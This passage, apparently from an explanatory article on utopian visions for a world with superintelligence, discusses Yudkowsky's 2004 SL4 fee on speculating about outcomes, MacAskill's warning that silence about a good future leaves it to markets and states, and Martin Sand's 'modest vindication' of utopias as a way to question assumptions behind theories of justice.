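| Viatopia | Not yet specified | Yes by intention, though its institutions should resist change | A safe passage through the arrival of superintelligence |

Yudkowsky, Ord and MacAskill postpone the choice of a final goal, but their proposals still require somebody to hold enormous power safely while everyone else decides. The proposals of More and Nozick require much less power but offer less protection against a single disastrous invention.

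### The cost of saying nothing

In 2004 Yudkowsky tried to discourage people from speculating about the result of his proposal. He thought arguing about it was fun but useless while the technical problem remained unsolved. Members of the SL4 list had to donate $10 to the Singularity Institute to argue about the outcome for 48 hours, or $1,000 for a pass that lasted until the Singularity, though anyone could still point out a problem for free.

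MacAskill thinks silence about what a good future would look like is now the greater danger. He told 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, that society was heading towards a future that was "just a void", and that as a moral philosopher he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like. If nobody offers a goal, he expects markets and rivalry between states to determine the outcome. Altman and Amodei have offered visions of their own, and people will find it harder to say what is missing from them if they have no alternative for comparison.

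The philosopher Martin Sand offers a more limited reason to describe utopias. In *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice* (2024), he argues that theories of justice rest on unstated assumptions that goods are scarce, that everyone dies and that people are only moderately generous. Describing a technological utopia makes us ask which of these conditions are permanent and what justice would require without them. Death, for example, currently breaks up fortunes and opens senior jobs to younger people. If people lived indefinitely, as the Extropians hoped, a fair society would need some other way to do both.

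Sand calls this a "modest vindication". He defends utopias as a way to question assumptions, but doesn't endorse their forecasts or treat utopias as instructions for governments. He dismisses many utopias as badly motivated and uninspiring, and accepts that more realistic pictures of the future may matter more for practical decisions. He also warns that moving part of the way towards a utopia can leave a society worse off. A treatment for ageing that only the rich could afford would bring the Extropians' future closer, but could also keep the same few families in power for centuries.
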